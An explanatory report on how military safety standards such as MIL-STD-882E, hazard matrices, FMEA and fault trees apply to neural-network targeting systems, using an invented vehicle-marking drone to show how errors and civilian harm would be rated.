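# Safety Assurance of Military AI: Hazard Analysis, Training Data and Adversaries

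## How aircraft, medical devices and weapons are assessed for safety

In a safety assessment, engineers identify how a machine could harm people, reduce that danger, and give whoever approves the machine grounds for accepting the danger that remains. The aim is assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets a stated safety claim in a stated use. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) dates safety engineering as a discipline to around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that avoidable design flaws had caused many of their losses and accidents. The paper credits the discipline's later use in aerospace and medical devices with a significant fall in accidents.

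Armed forces are now fielding systems built on machine learning, which is software whose behaviour is derived from examples rather than written instructions. Specialists disagree about whether the established methods can provide assurance for such systems on a battlefield. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes building AI-specific methods on the American military safety standard. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI, argues for a moratorium until rigorous evidence exists.

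### The common sequence

The details vary between industries, but the order of work is much the same. For American weapons it stands in MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which divides the work into eight elements. With some merging, they come to this:

1. Define the system and its use. A "system" in MIL-STD-882E includes people and data as well as hardware and software, all within a stated environment. An operator at a screen is therefore part of what engineers assess.
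2. Identify the hazards. Analysts go through the equipment, the points where people interact with it and the setting of its use, and they draw on accident records from similar systems. Each hazard goes into a tracking log open to both contractor and government.
3. Rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.
4. Derive safety requirements, and choose measures to meet them. The best measure is a design without the hazard. Failing that, engineers alter the design to make the harm rarer or milder, then add protective devices, then warnings. Procedures and training come last, and for hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone, a programme should avoid relying on those alone.
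5. Verify and validate the measures by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.
6. Accept the remaining risk. The responsible authority does this before the system exposes anyone to a known hazard. At the two highest risk levels a representative of the users must formally agree.
7. Monitor the system in service. Accident reports and user feedback may reveal a new hazard, or show that a known one is worse than anyone thought, and the authority then has to accept the revised risk afresh.

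The same document defines acceptable risk as the risk that the authority is willing to take without further measures. The sixth step is therefore an official's decision. The first five steps are meant to inform it, but weak evidence alone does not prevent the official from accepting the risk.

In aviation, verification means checking that the finished design meets its requirements, and validation means checking that the requirements were the right ones. MIL-STD-882E applies both terms to safety measures. For a metal guard on a factory press, verification means checking that the guard is in place as drawn, and validation means checking that it keeps hands out.

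Civil industries have their own documents for this. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of a whole aircraft and its systems, including both of those checks. Its companion, *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), covers the safety analysis. DO-178C covers airborne software. The American regulator, the FAA, accepts it as one way of showing compliance, though not the only one, in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). For medical devices, ISO 14971 describes how a manufacturer manages risk over a device's life, and IEC 62304 sets out how it should develop and maintain the software.

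### Hazards, risks and failures

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. A cracked fuel line in an aircraft is a hazard even if it never causes a fire. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which nobody may use the system without further measures.

A failure mode is a particular way in which a component can fail to do its job. A valve, for example, can stick open or stick shut. Failures are either random or systematic, and much of the argument about AI depends on this distinction. Random failures come from wear or chance, and engineers can count them over many identical parts and state a rate, such as a mean time between failures. Systematic failures are built in through design, code or data, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. Khlaaf gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly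 access the same stored value at the same moment. Only a change to the design removes such a fault. Running a second copy of the program does not protect against it, because both copies fail under the same conditions.

A neural network's errors are mostly systematic in this sense. If it mistakes a pick-up truck with a roof load for a rocket launcher, it will do so again in the same light and from the same angle, on every aircraft that uses the network.

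### Working as intended and doing no unacceptable harm

A machine can hurt someone even when it does exactly what its makers wanted, so safety engineers keep safety requirements separate from requirements about the machine's job. Khlaaf illustrates this with a self-driving car. The job requirement is that the car shall get into the right lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that the car shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reaches its lane by cutting in meets the first requirement but violates the second.

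Khlaaf criticises AI developers for often treating a system as safe once its behaviour matches human intentions and values, a property the field calls alignment. Developers can include "cause no harm" in those intentions, but Khlaaf argues that even well-meant specifications leave hazards that nobody has looked for, so somebody still has to do the risk assessment. This seems right for a car. Assessing a weapon is harder because it is meant to destroy something, so the assessment has to separate the harm a commander ordered from the harm nobody wanted.

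### What training leaves unwritten

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters, often many millions of them. To train one to recognise vehicles, developers collect images and have people label each one as showing, say, a military vehicle or a civilian one. The network starts with more or less arbitrary parameters and guesses. A formula called the loss turns the gap between guess and label into a number. An algorithm then works out, for every parameter, which small change would lower that number, and makes the change. After many passes through the collection the guesses mostly match the labels. In symbols, training searches for parameters θ that make this average small:

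(1/n) · Σ loss( f_θ(x_i), y_i )

Here x_i is one of the n training images, y_i is its label and f_θ(x_i) is the network's guess. The sum covers only the training images, so it does not directly constrain the network's answer to an image unlike any of them. It is also an average, so unless the developers weight it, mistaking an ambulance for an armoured car counts no more than the reverse, although the first error may kill a patient and the second may let a target go.

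Nobody writes down that a tank has tracks and a turret, and nobody can find such a rule simply by reading the finished parameters. As Khlaaf puts it, the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. This matters for the fifth step of the sequence because conventional verification compares a program with its requirements one by one. Here the only requirement may be to mark military vehicles, and the data determine everything else about the network's behaviour.

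### The military systems at issue

The American armed forces already use AI widely. The Department of Defense had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That total covers the whole department, not just weapons. The applications related to the use of force fall roughly into target recognition, decision support, and autonomous vehicles and weapons.

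Target recognition software finds and labels objects in imagery. Maven, a flagship AI project the department set up in 2017, does this for images and video so that commands can locate objects in near real time.

Decision support covers software that sorts information for a person or proposes what to do. It may include large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) reports that American intelligence agencies use AI to find potential targets for strikes. The defence bill it describes, which was then close to passage, also called for testing standards wherever those agencies use publicly available models such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The AI Now Institute points to Lavender and Gospel, two systems used in Gaza to select targets in large numbers, and blames them for many civilian deaths. It adds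 that no evaluation of either system is public. Outsiders therefore cannot check the makers' claims of precision or measure how much of the harm came from software errors.

Autonomous vehicles and weapons act for some time without continuous human control. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to develop them, including drones, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Among the uses it examined, GAO also found agentic AI, which is software that carries out a chain of tasks by itself and can be used in any of these areas.

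It is less clear how well assessment is keeping pace. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, and KJZZ reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis. More worryingly, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, the last step of the sequence. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The department's own oversight is also thin. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April. Hegseth defended the hurry in January, telling an audience that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

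### An aircraft that marks vehicles

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft films a contested district, and its neural network draws a mark around each vehicle it classifies as military. A remote operator looks at the marked image and approves or rejects each marked vehicle for attack. The aircraft and its numbers are invented for illustration.

On test images from the same collection as its training images, the network marks 95 of every 100 military vehicles and wrongly marks 2 of every 100 civilian ones. Along a front-line road where half of 1,000 vehicles are military, it produces 475 correct marks and 10 wrong ones, so about 2% of its marks are on civilian vehicles. Over a town where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the same error rates produce 19 correct marks and about 20 wrong ones, so about half the marks on the operator's screen are on civilian vehicles. The sequence therefore starts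 with the use, and engineers write down an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system should work safely. The AI Now Institute likewise insists that assessments address specific uses and contexts of deployment.

One hazard is that a civilian vehicle is marked as military while the operator decides whether to attack. Someone could die, so the severity is in the top category. A safety requirement might limit the share of military marks that fall on civilian vehicles, and engineers can verify on stored images that the system stays within that limit. Validation is harder because it needs evidence from the place of use. Monitoring is also difficult because developers can learn from the operator's rejections which errors were caught, but a destroyed vehicle may leave little evidence of whether its mark was right.

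### Data, adversary and intent

The established methods were developed for machines that differ from this aircraft in three ways, each of which could undermine a different part of the sequence.

Training data is one difficulty in assessing a neural network. An engineer who assesses a pump has written requirements for it and failure records from similar pumps. The network's behaviour depends on its training images, which may come from another season, another country or an earlier war. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift, and a test on images from the old collection will not reveal it.

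SAE International leaves security threats out of ARP4761A, and ARP4754B refers readers to a separate document for them. Safety and security are divided because, as Khlaaf explains, safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from hostile surroundings. On a battlefield the two overlap, since an enemy who alters what the camera sees can cause a strike on a bus. Khlaaf allows for this by treating a threat as a kind of hazard. Such a hazard is hard to rate. An opponent, unlike fog, can wait for the moment when an attack will do most damage, so past frequency may be a poor guide to likelihood.

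The last difference is that weapons are meant to cause harm. MIL-STD-882E aims to prevent mishaps, which the Department of Defense defines as events that result in "unintentional" death, injury or damage. The word "unintentional" excludes a weapon's ordinary effect on its target from the assessment, but it is hard to apply when an operator means to destroy a vehicle and is mistaken about who is in it. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a September 2023 change to the standard that partly addresses this problem. The change added the risk of civilian harm to the foreword, defined the term, and included civilian-harm requirements among the examples that a programme should identify at the start. It came out of a departmental plan that also aims to reduce the misidentification of targets. But Hales lists no change to the definition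 of a mishap, so it remains unclear whether a strike carried out as ordered on a misidentified vehicle counts as one.

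## Rating hazards and setting an acceptable level of risk

After listing the hazards, analysts rate each one so that officials can decide which to fix and which to accept. MIL-STD-882E provides two rating scales and a table that combines them. The scales work well for a pump with years of service records but less well for a neural network that marks vehicles, mainly because nobody knows how often the network will be wrong in a new place.

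### Severity, probability and the matrix

The severity scale has four categories:

- Catastrophic (1): death, permanent total disability, significant and irreversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million
- Critical (2): permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million
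- Marginal (3): an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million
- Negligible (4): anything milder

The top category covers one or more deaths, so wrongly marking a car carrying only its driver gets the same rating as wrongly marking a full bus.

The probability scale runs from A (Frequent) to E (Improbable), and level F is for hazards that engineers have eliminated. A programme should generally use measured rates where representative data exist, and otherwise it relies on verbal descriptions, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item" for level C. Improbable generally means less than one in a million, and each programme must document the numerical definitions it uses. The Department of Defense (2012) does not let programmes assign level F on the basis of training, doctrine or warnings, so training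 operators well can make a wrong strike less likely but does not eliminate the hazard.

The two ratings together give a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
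| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone rates at least Medium until engineers eliminate it. But the matrix does not prohibit any level of risk, and an official may accept even a High risk if the users' representative, who must be the official's peer, formally agrees. The standard does not name the officials who may accept each level. The 2012 text leaves that to a separate acquisition instruction, DoDI 5000.02, and Hales notes that the 2023 change refers to the whole 5000 series instead.

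The aircraft makes about 20 wrong marks on each pass over 1,000 vehicles in the town. If the operator rejects 99 of every 100 wrong marks, he or she will approve an attack on a civilian vehicle about once every five passes. Over the life of an aircraft, that rate is classed as Frequent, and the risk is High. Reducing the chance of a wrong approval to one in a million for each civilian vehicle filmed would require the operator to miss no more than one wrong mark in 20,000. These figures assume that the network errs as often over the town as it did on the test images, and without evidence for that, the probability rating is little more than a guess.

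### A separate route for software

The Department of Defense acknowledges a similar problem with software in general. According to its standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Programmes therefore rate software by the severity of the possible harm and by how much control the software has over the hardware, using five control categories. The severity and control category together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how much analysis and testing the programme must do (the "level of rigour").

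| Control category | What the software does | Index if the harm is Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no assured chance for anyone or anything to intervene | 1 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent safeguards | 2 |
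| 4 Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid a mishap | 3 |
| 5 No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it need not analyse the code, and at index 3 it need not analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety analysis or testing.

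A programme that skips some of this work must record the gap as a risk. The risk is rated High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk. This rule is useful for AI because it at least makes missing evidence visible, but it also allows a signed acceptance of the risk to replace the work.

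### The aircraft with and without an operator

Suppose the aircraft attacks whatever its network marks as military, and nobody can stop it. The harm is Catastrophic and the software is Autonomous, so the index is 1. If engineers add an independent device with enough time to abort the attack, the software moves to category 2, but the index stays at 1.

If an operator must approve each attack, the programme can argue that the operator completes the command, which puts the software in category 3 and changes the index to 2. The programme then no longer has to analyse the code, and any work it leaves undone counts as Serious instead of High, even though the network and its errors have not changed.

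The aircraft probably does not qualify for Category 3, which requires redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. The operator is a single safeguard, and not a very independent one, because they look at the same picture with the network's mark already on it. Category 2 fits better because it includes displays that require an operator's immediate action, where a software error will allow the accident or fail to prevent it. Under Category 2, the index goes back to 1.

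The definitions also do not specify how often the operator must catch errors, so a programme can claim credit for approval that is only nominal. This could well happen, since Just Security cites reporting that operators of Lavender often treated its recommendations as if they were human decisions.

A programme would misread the standard if it went further and described the marks as mere advice, which would be category 4 ("Influential"). The index would then fall to 3, missing work would count as Medium, and the users' representative would no longer have to agree formally. But category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term that the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible harm. It also excludes cases where an operator has to act to prevent an accident, and here the operator has to reject a mark to prevent a civilian's death. Programmes that present their software as decision support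 will still be tempted to choose this category because of its name.

Even the full set of tasks required at index 1 is poorly suited to a neural network. Reading the code will not reveal that the network tends to mistake loaded pick-up trucks for rocket launchers, and the required tasks do not mention training data. Testing can reveal the error, but only if someone thinks to include such trucks.

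### Civilian harm and intended harm

Analysts must decide whether a strike on a civilian vehicle belongs in the assessment before they can rate it. The 2012 text is mainly about protecting armed forces from their own equipment. It already required analysts to consider effects on the public, but its severity scale, which includes lost working days and repair bills, is better suited to a workplace. If a strike on the wrong target wrecks a $90,000 pump that supplies a village with water, the harm is Negligible when judged by the repair bill, while the crash of a $10 million drone in an empty field is Catastrophic.

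The 2023 change defines civilian harm broadly enough to cover the pump, because the definition includes damage to civilian objects and, as far as practicable, harm to the services that civilian life depends on. But Hales lists no matching change to the severity scale. The plan behind the change asked for weapon features such as an abort after launch or an adjustable explosive yield. An abort would spare a wrongly marked van only if someone noticed the mistake in time.

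*Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, by two Pentagon engineering officials (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), lists AI targeting tools among the ways engineers can reduce risks to civilians. This is plausible, since a network might flag an ambulance that an operator had overlooked. The same network can be both a hazard and a safeguard, so analysts who rate only its misidentifications will miss the harm it may prevent.

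Existing terms also do not distinguish a weapon's failures from its successes very well. A strike on a misidentified van may not count as a mishap, because the strike was deliberate. "Civilian harm" is defined by the result, so a count of it also includes bystander deaths that a commander foresaw and lawfully accepted, and cannot show whether the network failed.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a more promising term, "unintended engagements". According to DeLuca and Vega's summary, the directive requires the department's research and engineering office to set standards for testing and safety certification, with a focus on the risk of such engagements. An attack can be deliberate and still hit something that nobody meant to attack. Engineers could count every case in which the aircraft's mark leads an operator to destroy a vehicle that the operator would have rejected if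 they had known what it was. The count would include the van but not the foreseen bystander, whose case would be left to the law of war.

MIL-STD-882E sets a precedent for counting the effects of deliberate acts. Its definition of a mishap includes environmental damage from planned events, so a programme must treat pollution from a planned test firing as a mishap.

### The Army's changes and the unfinished revision

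Some military safety offices are already adapting the method. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes current safety requirements as "likely not adapted" to systems with AI. The safety office at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has begun to update its own software safety regulation. The processes Mutuel lists for the update follow much the same sequence as the Pentagon's, from the criteria for severity and control authority to the level of rigour and the handling of defects.

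The office also wants to fill the gap over data. Its concerns include whether the training data cover the cases that matter for safety, whether training and testing are independent, and what limits to place on pruning (removing parts of a network to make it smaller). It plans to draw on STPA, a method for finding commands that are unsafe in context, though Mutuel does not consider it a complete solution.

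The Army has so far assessed the risk in a piece of equipment separately from the risk in an operation. Mutuel proposes combining them into a "composite risk". The commands that receive a system would be responsible for monitoring its AI. This would suit the vehicle marker, because its marks are far less reliable over the town than along the front-line road, and a rating of the network alone would not show that difference.

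The office expects to review systems that range from simple assistance to AI decisions that a human can override, but not yet systems whose decisions nobody can override. In most cases, it will therefore have to decide how much credit to give a programme for having a person in the loop.

Mutuel lists both AI and civilian harm as planned subjects for MIL-STD-882F, the next version of the Pentagon-wide standard. That version has been in preparation for years. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a January 2021 draft by the headquarters of Air Force Materiel Command. The covering letter called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking" and observed that software hazard analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The draft added machine learning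 to the software process and defined some tasks for contractors. But the AI criticality matrix and index, which a programme would presumably have used to determine how much work a neural network needs, were still unfinished.

Bruce Nagy, a Navy systems engineer, offers a possible substitute. According to Green, Nagy's guidelines contain fourteen tasks covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. Which tasks the developers carry out depends on how much confidence they need.

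Progress on the standard has been slow, partly because the Pentagon had to consider using a civilian standard instead. According to Hales, the Pentagon's working group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, SAE International's GEIA-STD-0010. The group rejected it in December 2022. Among other faults, it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before exposing people to a hazard.

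In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega (*MIL-STD-882E*, 2024) reported that the group had found 62 gaps in the existing standard but had not yet decided whether to revise it, cancel it or replace parts of it. If the Pentagon's standardisation council approved a revision, the Air Force would publish 882F in increments and then plan another version, 882G.

The Pentagon does not appear to have issued MIL-STD-882F as of August 2026. Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules dated 1 May, still refers to MIL-STD-882E for High risks. GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), listed the 2023 version of the standard as the most current in June 2026, and AcqNotes, a reference site on defence acquisition, still gave that version in August. Programmes that field AI today therefore work from a standard whose basic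 text dates from 2012, plus whatever their own service has added.

### Who should set the threshold

Better categories would not settle how many wrong strikes are acceptable. A programme could set its limit per mark, per civilian vehicle, per flight or over the life of the fleet, and the same network might pass on one measure and fail on another. MIL-STD-882E leaves both the measure and the limit to the responsible authority.

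Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the public should set the acceptable level of risk through its institutions. They build on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk during the Cold War. Starr distinguished the technical work of estimating how likely a technology is to kill people from the decision about how many deaths are tolerable, which depends on what people value and what they get in return. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with the estimate. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level that people accept in everyday life.

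According to Khlaaf and Myers West, elected representatives, regulators and experts set American risk thresholds for dangerous technologies through broad deliberation. AI has had no comparable process. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have instead set their own thresholds, citing a race with China to justify weaker ones. As a result, developers who stand to gain from a system's adoption help decide how many deaths from it are acceptable.

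The authors use safety integrity levels (SILs) to show what a real threshold looks like. These grade how reliably a protective function must work when something calls on it:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

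Suppose a chemical plant without a shut-off valve would have a fatal explosion every 10 years, and society will tolerate one every 20,000 years. The valve must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3. Engineers can estimate how often the plant would explode and test how often the valve sticks, but they can't derive the tolerable rate of one explosion every 20,000 years from either result.

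Operator approval is the aircraft's nearest equivalent to the valve. An operator who misses one wrong mark in 100 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. But choosing a level requires a tolerable number of wrong strikes, and no such number exists. The analogy also overstates the operator's reliability, because a SIL expresses reliability as a single rate, while a person who cannot tell a loaded pick-up truck from a rocket launcher on a grainy image will miss that error nearly every time.

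The case for separating the estimate of risk from the decision to accept it is strong, but the appeal to existing military practice is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West want policymakers to preserve established military thresholds, and say the 882 standard defines thresholds for acceptable risk. But the standard's matrix sets no upper limit on acceptable risk, and an official can accept a High risk without public debate. If thresholds should be set through democratic deliberation, the Pentagon's current practice also falls short.

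It is also unclear which public should deliberate. The drivers in the filmed town will probably have no vote in the country that flies the aircraft. Khlaaf and Myers West recognise part of this problem. They call for bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and judges, and want those bodies to consider "to whom safety is afforded". They do not propose an answer, and they concede that agreeing on thresholds can take decades.

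### Comparison with human performance and the cost of delay

Some people reject absolute thresholds. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, they argue that an AI system that automates human work should be acceptable if it performs as well as an average person. This argument has clear merit in war, because soldiers also misidentify vehicles. If the network would cause fewer wrong strikes than a tired analyst, refusing to use it could lead to more deaths.

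Khlaaf and Myers West answer that this confuses how well a system does its job with the harm it may cause while doing it. They add that AI fails in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human failures, so its hazards need the same analysis as those of any other dangerous machine. They also cite research on self-driving cars, where critics have found that misleading comparisons with human drivers excused poor reliability.

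Their point about different failures matters most, because a network can do much more harm than an analyst with the same average error rate. Suppose each wrongly marks 2% of civilian vehicles. The analyst's mistakes may be scattered, while the network's may all fall on pick-up trucks with roof loads, so that builders and market traders bear nearly the whole risk. The network may also check far more vehicles. An analyst who checks 50 civilian vehicles a day would make one mistake, while a network that checks 1,000 would make 20.

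The comparison with human performance is still useful. A commander choosing between an analyst and a network needs to know which is less likely to pick the wrong vehicle, and an absolute threshold that both fail does not help with that choice. It seems more sensible to require a system to match human performance, both on total harm and on each important type of vehicle, and also to keep harm below a fixed limit.

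The other reply is that caution may lead to more deaths than it prevents if a rival fields AI first. Hegseth's remark about the risks of moving too slowly is a version of this argument. Khlaaf and Myers West regard the supposed race as unsubstantiated and argue that hurried adoption could leave American forces with unreliable systems that an enemy can exploit. Neither side can easily prove its forecast.

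MIL-STD-882E leaves room for urgency, since it defines system safety as achieving acceptable risk within the constraints of "operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost". An official who thinks that delay is more dangerous can accept a High risk and record that decision. Urgency gives engineers no reason to lower the risk rating.

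## Failure mode analysis and fault trees applied to neural networks

A hazard rating requires an estimate of how often something will go wrong. Engineers have long used two methods to derive that estimate from the parts of a machine. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a component and works forward to the harm its failure could cause, while a fault tree starts with the harm and works back to its causes. Both can help analysts find problems in a system that contains a neural network, but the probabilities they produce for the network are much less trustworthy.

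### The FMEA worksheet

NASA used FMEA on the space shuttle, and Rismani and colleagues also mention its use in American nuclear power plants. Analysts fill in a table in which each row lists a component, a way it could fail, the effect, the cause, and whatever might reveal the failure before it does harm. They then score severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection from 1 to 10. A detection score of 10 means that almost nobody would notice the failure in time. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

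Three rows for the vehicle-marking aircraft might look like this, with invented scores:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Detection | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Lens fogs over | No usable picture, so the operator calls off the attack | A worn seal lets in moisture | Operator sees the blur at once | 4 × 5 × 1 = 20 |
| Neural network | Marks a pick-up truck with a roof load as a rocket launcher | Operator approves an attack on civilians | Few loaded pick-ups among the training images | Operator checks the picture | 10 × 3 × 7 = 210 |
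| Display | Mark lags behind the video and settles on the next vehicle | Operator approves an attack on civilians | Delay in the data link | Operator may see the mark jump | 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 |

The camera's occurrence score can come from records, because the seal's maker may know how often it fails per flying hour, but the network's score of 3 is a guess. The score might be 9 over a market town full of builders' pick-ups, which would triple the priority number to 630 without any change to the network.

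Checklists can help analysts think of failure modes. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a software checklist with five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and value. For the aircraft, "omission" might suggest a tank with no mark, and "late" might suggest the lagging mark in the third row. The paper adds that analysts may need further guidewords for machine learning.

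### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The priority number is flawed, for hardware as well as for neural networks, because it multiplies scores that are only ranks. Ranks do not show the size of the gaps between them, so multiplying them is not the same as multiplying probabilities. On the occurrence scale in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the lowest score means a failure in fewer than 0.01% of cases and the highest means a failure in more than 5%, so the frequency rises at least 500-fold while the score rises tenfold.

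Very different failures can also get the same number, because the thousand possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, gave 72 to two failures of an AI system that plans radiotherapy. One was staff not fully understanding their procedures or training, which was severe and common but almost certain to be detected (9 × 8 × 1). The other was a user importing an outdated version of the treatment plan, which was rarer and less severe but harder to detect (6 × 2 × 6). A team working down the list would treat them as equally urgent.

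A rare and obvious failure that could kill someone may score only 10 × 1 × 1 = 10, the same as a trivial one that happens all the time. The matrix in MIL-STD-882E avoids this by keeping a potentially fatal hazard at Medium or above until engineers eliminate it. Teams that use FMEA can get some of the same protection by sorting their rows by severity first.

### Fault trees

A fault tree has one unwanted event at the top, such as "the operator approves an attack on a civilian vehicle". Analysts work down through its causes and connect them with logic gates. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough, and the probabilities roughly add if the causes are rare.

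Suppose that when the aircraft films a civilian vehicle, the network wrongly marks it with probability 0.02 and the display shifts another vehicle's mark onto it with probability 0.001. An OR gate combines these into about 0.021. For a wrong approval, the operator must also fail to reject the mark, which happens with probability 0.01. The AND gate gives 0.021 × 0.01 = 0.00021, or about one wrong approval for every 4,800 civilian vehicles.

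This calculation is valid only if the 0.01 comes from tests on marks that were wrong. If the programme tested the operator on a random mix of vehicles, the figure is probably too low, because a truck that fools the network in poor light may well fool a person too. If the operator misses a quarter of such marks, the top event is 25 times as likely as calculated.

### When two detectors fail together

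The same problem arises when engineers add a second detector to cover for the first. Suppose two detectors look for ambulances, each misses one with probability 0.001, and an ambulance is in danger only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss once in a million ambulances. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both. With p for the chance of a miss and β for the shared fraction:

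P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.0000008 ≈ 0.0001

Both now miss about once in 10,000 ambulances, roughly a hundred times as often. Nearly all of that comes from the shared causes, so a third detector with the same weakness would hardly help. The result is very sensitive to the shared fraction:

| Share of misses in common | Both detectors miss about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
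| 1% | 91,000 |
| 10% | 9,900 |
| 50% | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000 |

Two neural networks can have many more causes of failure in common than two pumps, which might share a power supply or a faulty batch of bearings. If developers train both networks on similar images and none shows an ambulance covered in dust, training never corrects either network for missing one. Developers may also start both from the same pre-trained network, or use labels that contain the same contractor's mistakes. Some pictures are hard for any model, and an enemy may find one attack that fools several models at once.

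*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) measured this overlap in other kinds of model and found a strong correlation between the errors of two neural networks tested on the same tables of data. Correlations were less widespread among image classifiers than among language models, which is mildly encouraging for vehicle detectors. But when misses are rare, even a weak correlation matters. A correlation of 0.1 between the misses of the two ambulance detectors would again make them miss together about once in 10,000.

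*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two models chose the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, and also if both were individually accurate. A programme that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get less independence than it expects. The measure does not provide a value for β, because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. It is still relevant where a disagreement between detectors would alert the operator, because two detectors that make the same mistake give no warning.

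*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents built on the same model failed together so often that multiplying their individual reliabilities was invalid.

None of this gives a shared fraction for military vehicle detectors, so a programme would have to measure its own. Directly testing the claim of one joint miss in a million would take about 3 million independent test cases to support it with 95% confidence, even if there were no joint misses.

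### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf thinks that FMEA and fault trees are the wrong tools for measuring the safety of AI. Engineers developed them for hardware parts with known functions, measured failure rates and known repair times. Software fails systematically, because of faults in its design, and Khlaaf considers it "technically infeasible" to measure its safety as though it failed at random. Trying to do so would also do little to uncover those faults. Khlaaf suspects that the name "software FMEA" has misled some AI developers, because the term usually refers to analysis of low-level programmable devices such as industrial controllers.

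Another objection is that these methods concentrate on failures of individual parts, while harm can also come from interactions between working parts. For example, an operator who has seen hundreds of correct marks may start approving them without looking, and a row about a broken component in a failure mode table would not cover this.

Engineers usually develop ordinary software with stricter methods when the stakes are higher, as under the software criticality index in MIL-STD-882E. But Khlaaf argues that many of the methods used to gain confidence in such software, including formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not carry over to machine learning models, and that equivalents are missing or still in development.

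It is possible to reply that a systematic failure can still have a rate. The trained network may always give the same answer to the same picture, but the pictures vary, so its overall error rate is an average over the types of vehicle it meets:

error rate = Σ (share of vehicles of each type) × (error rate for that type)
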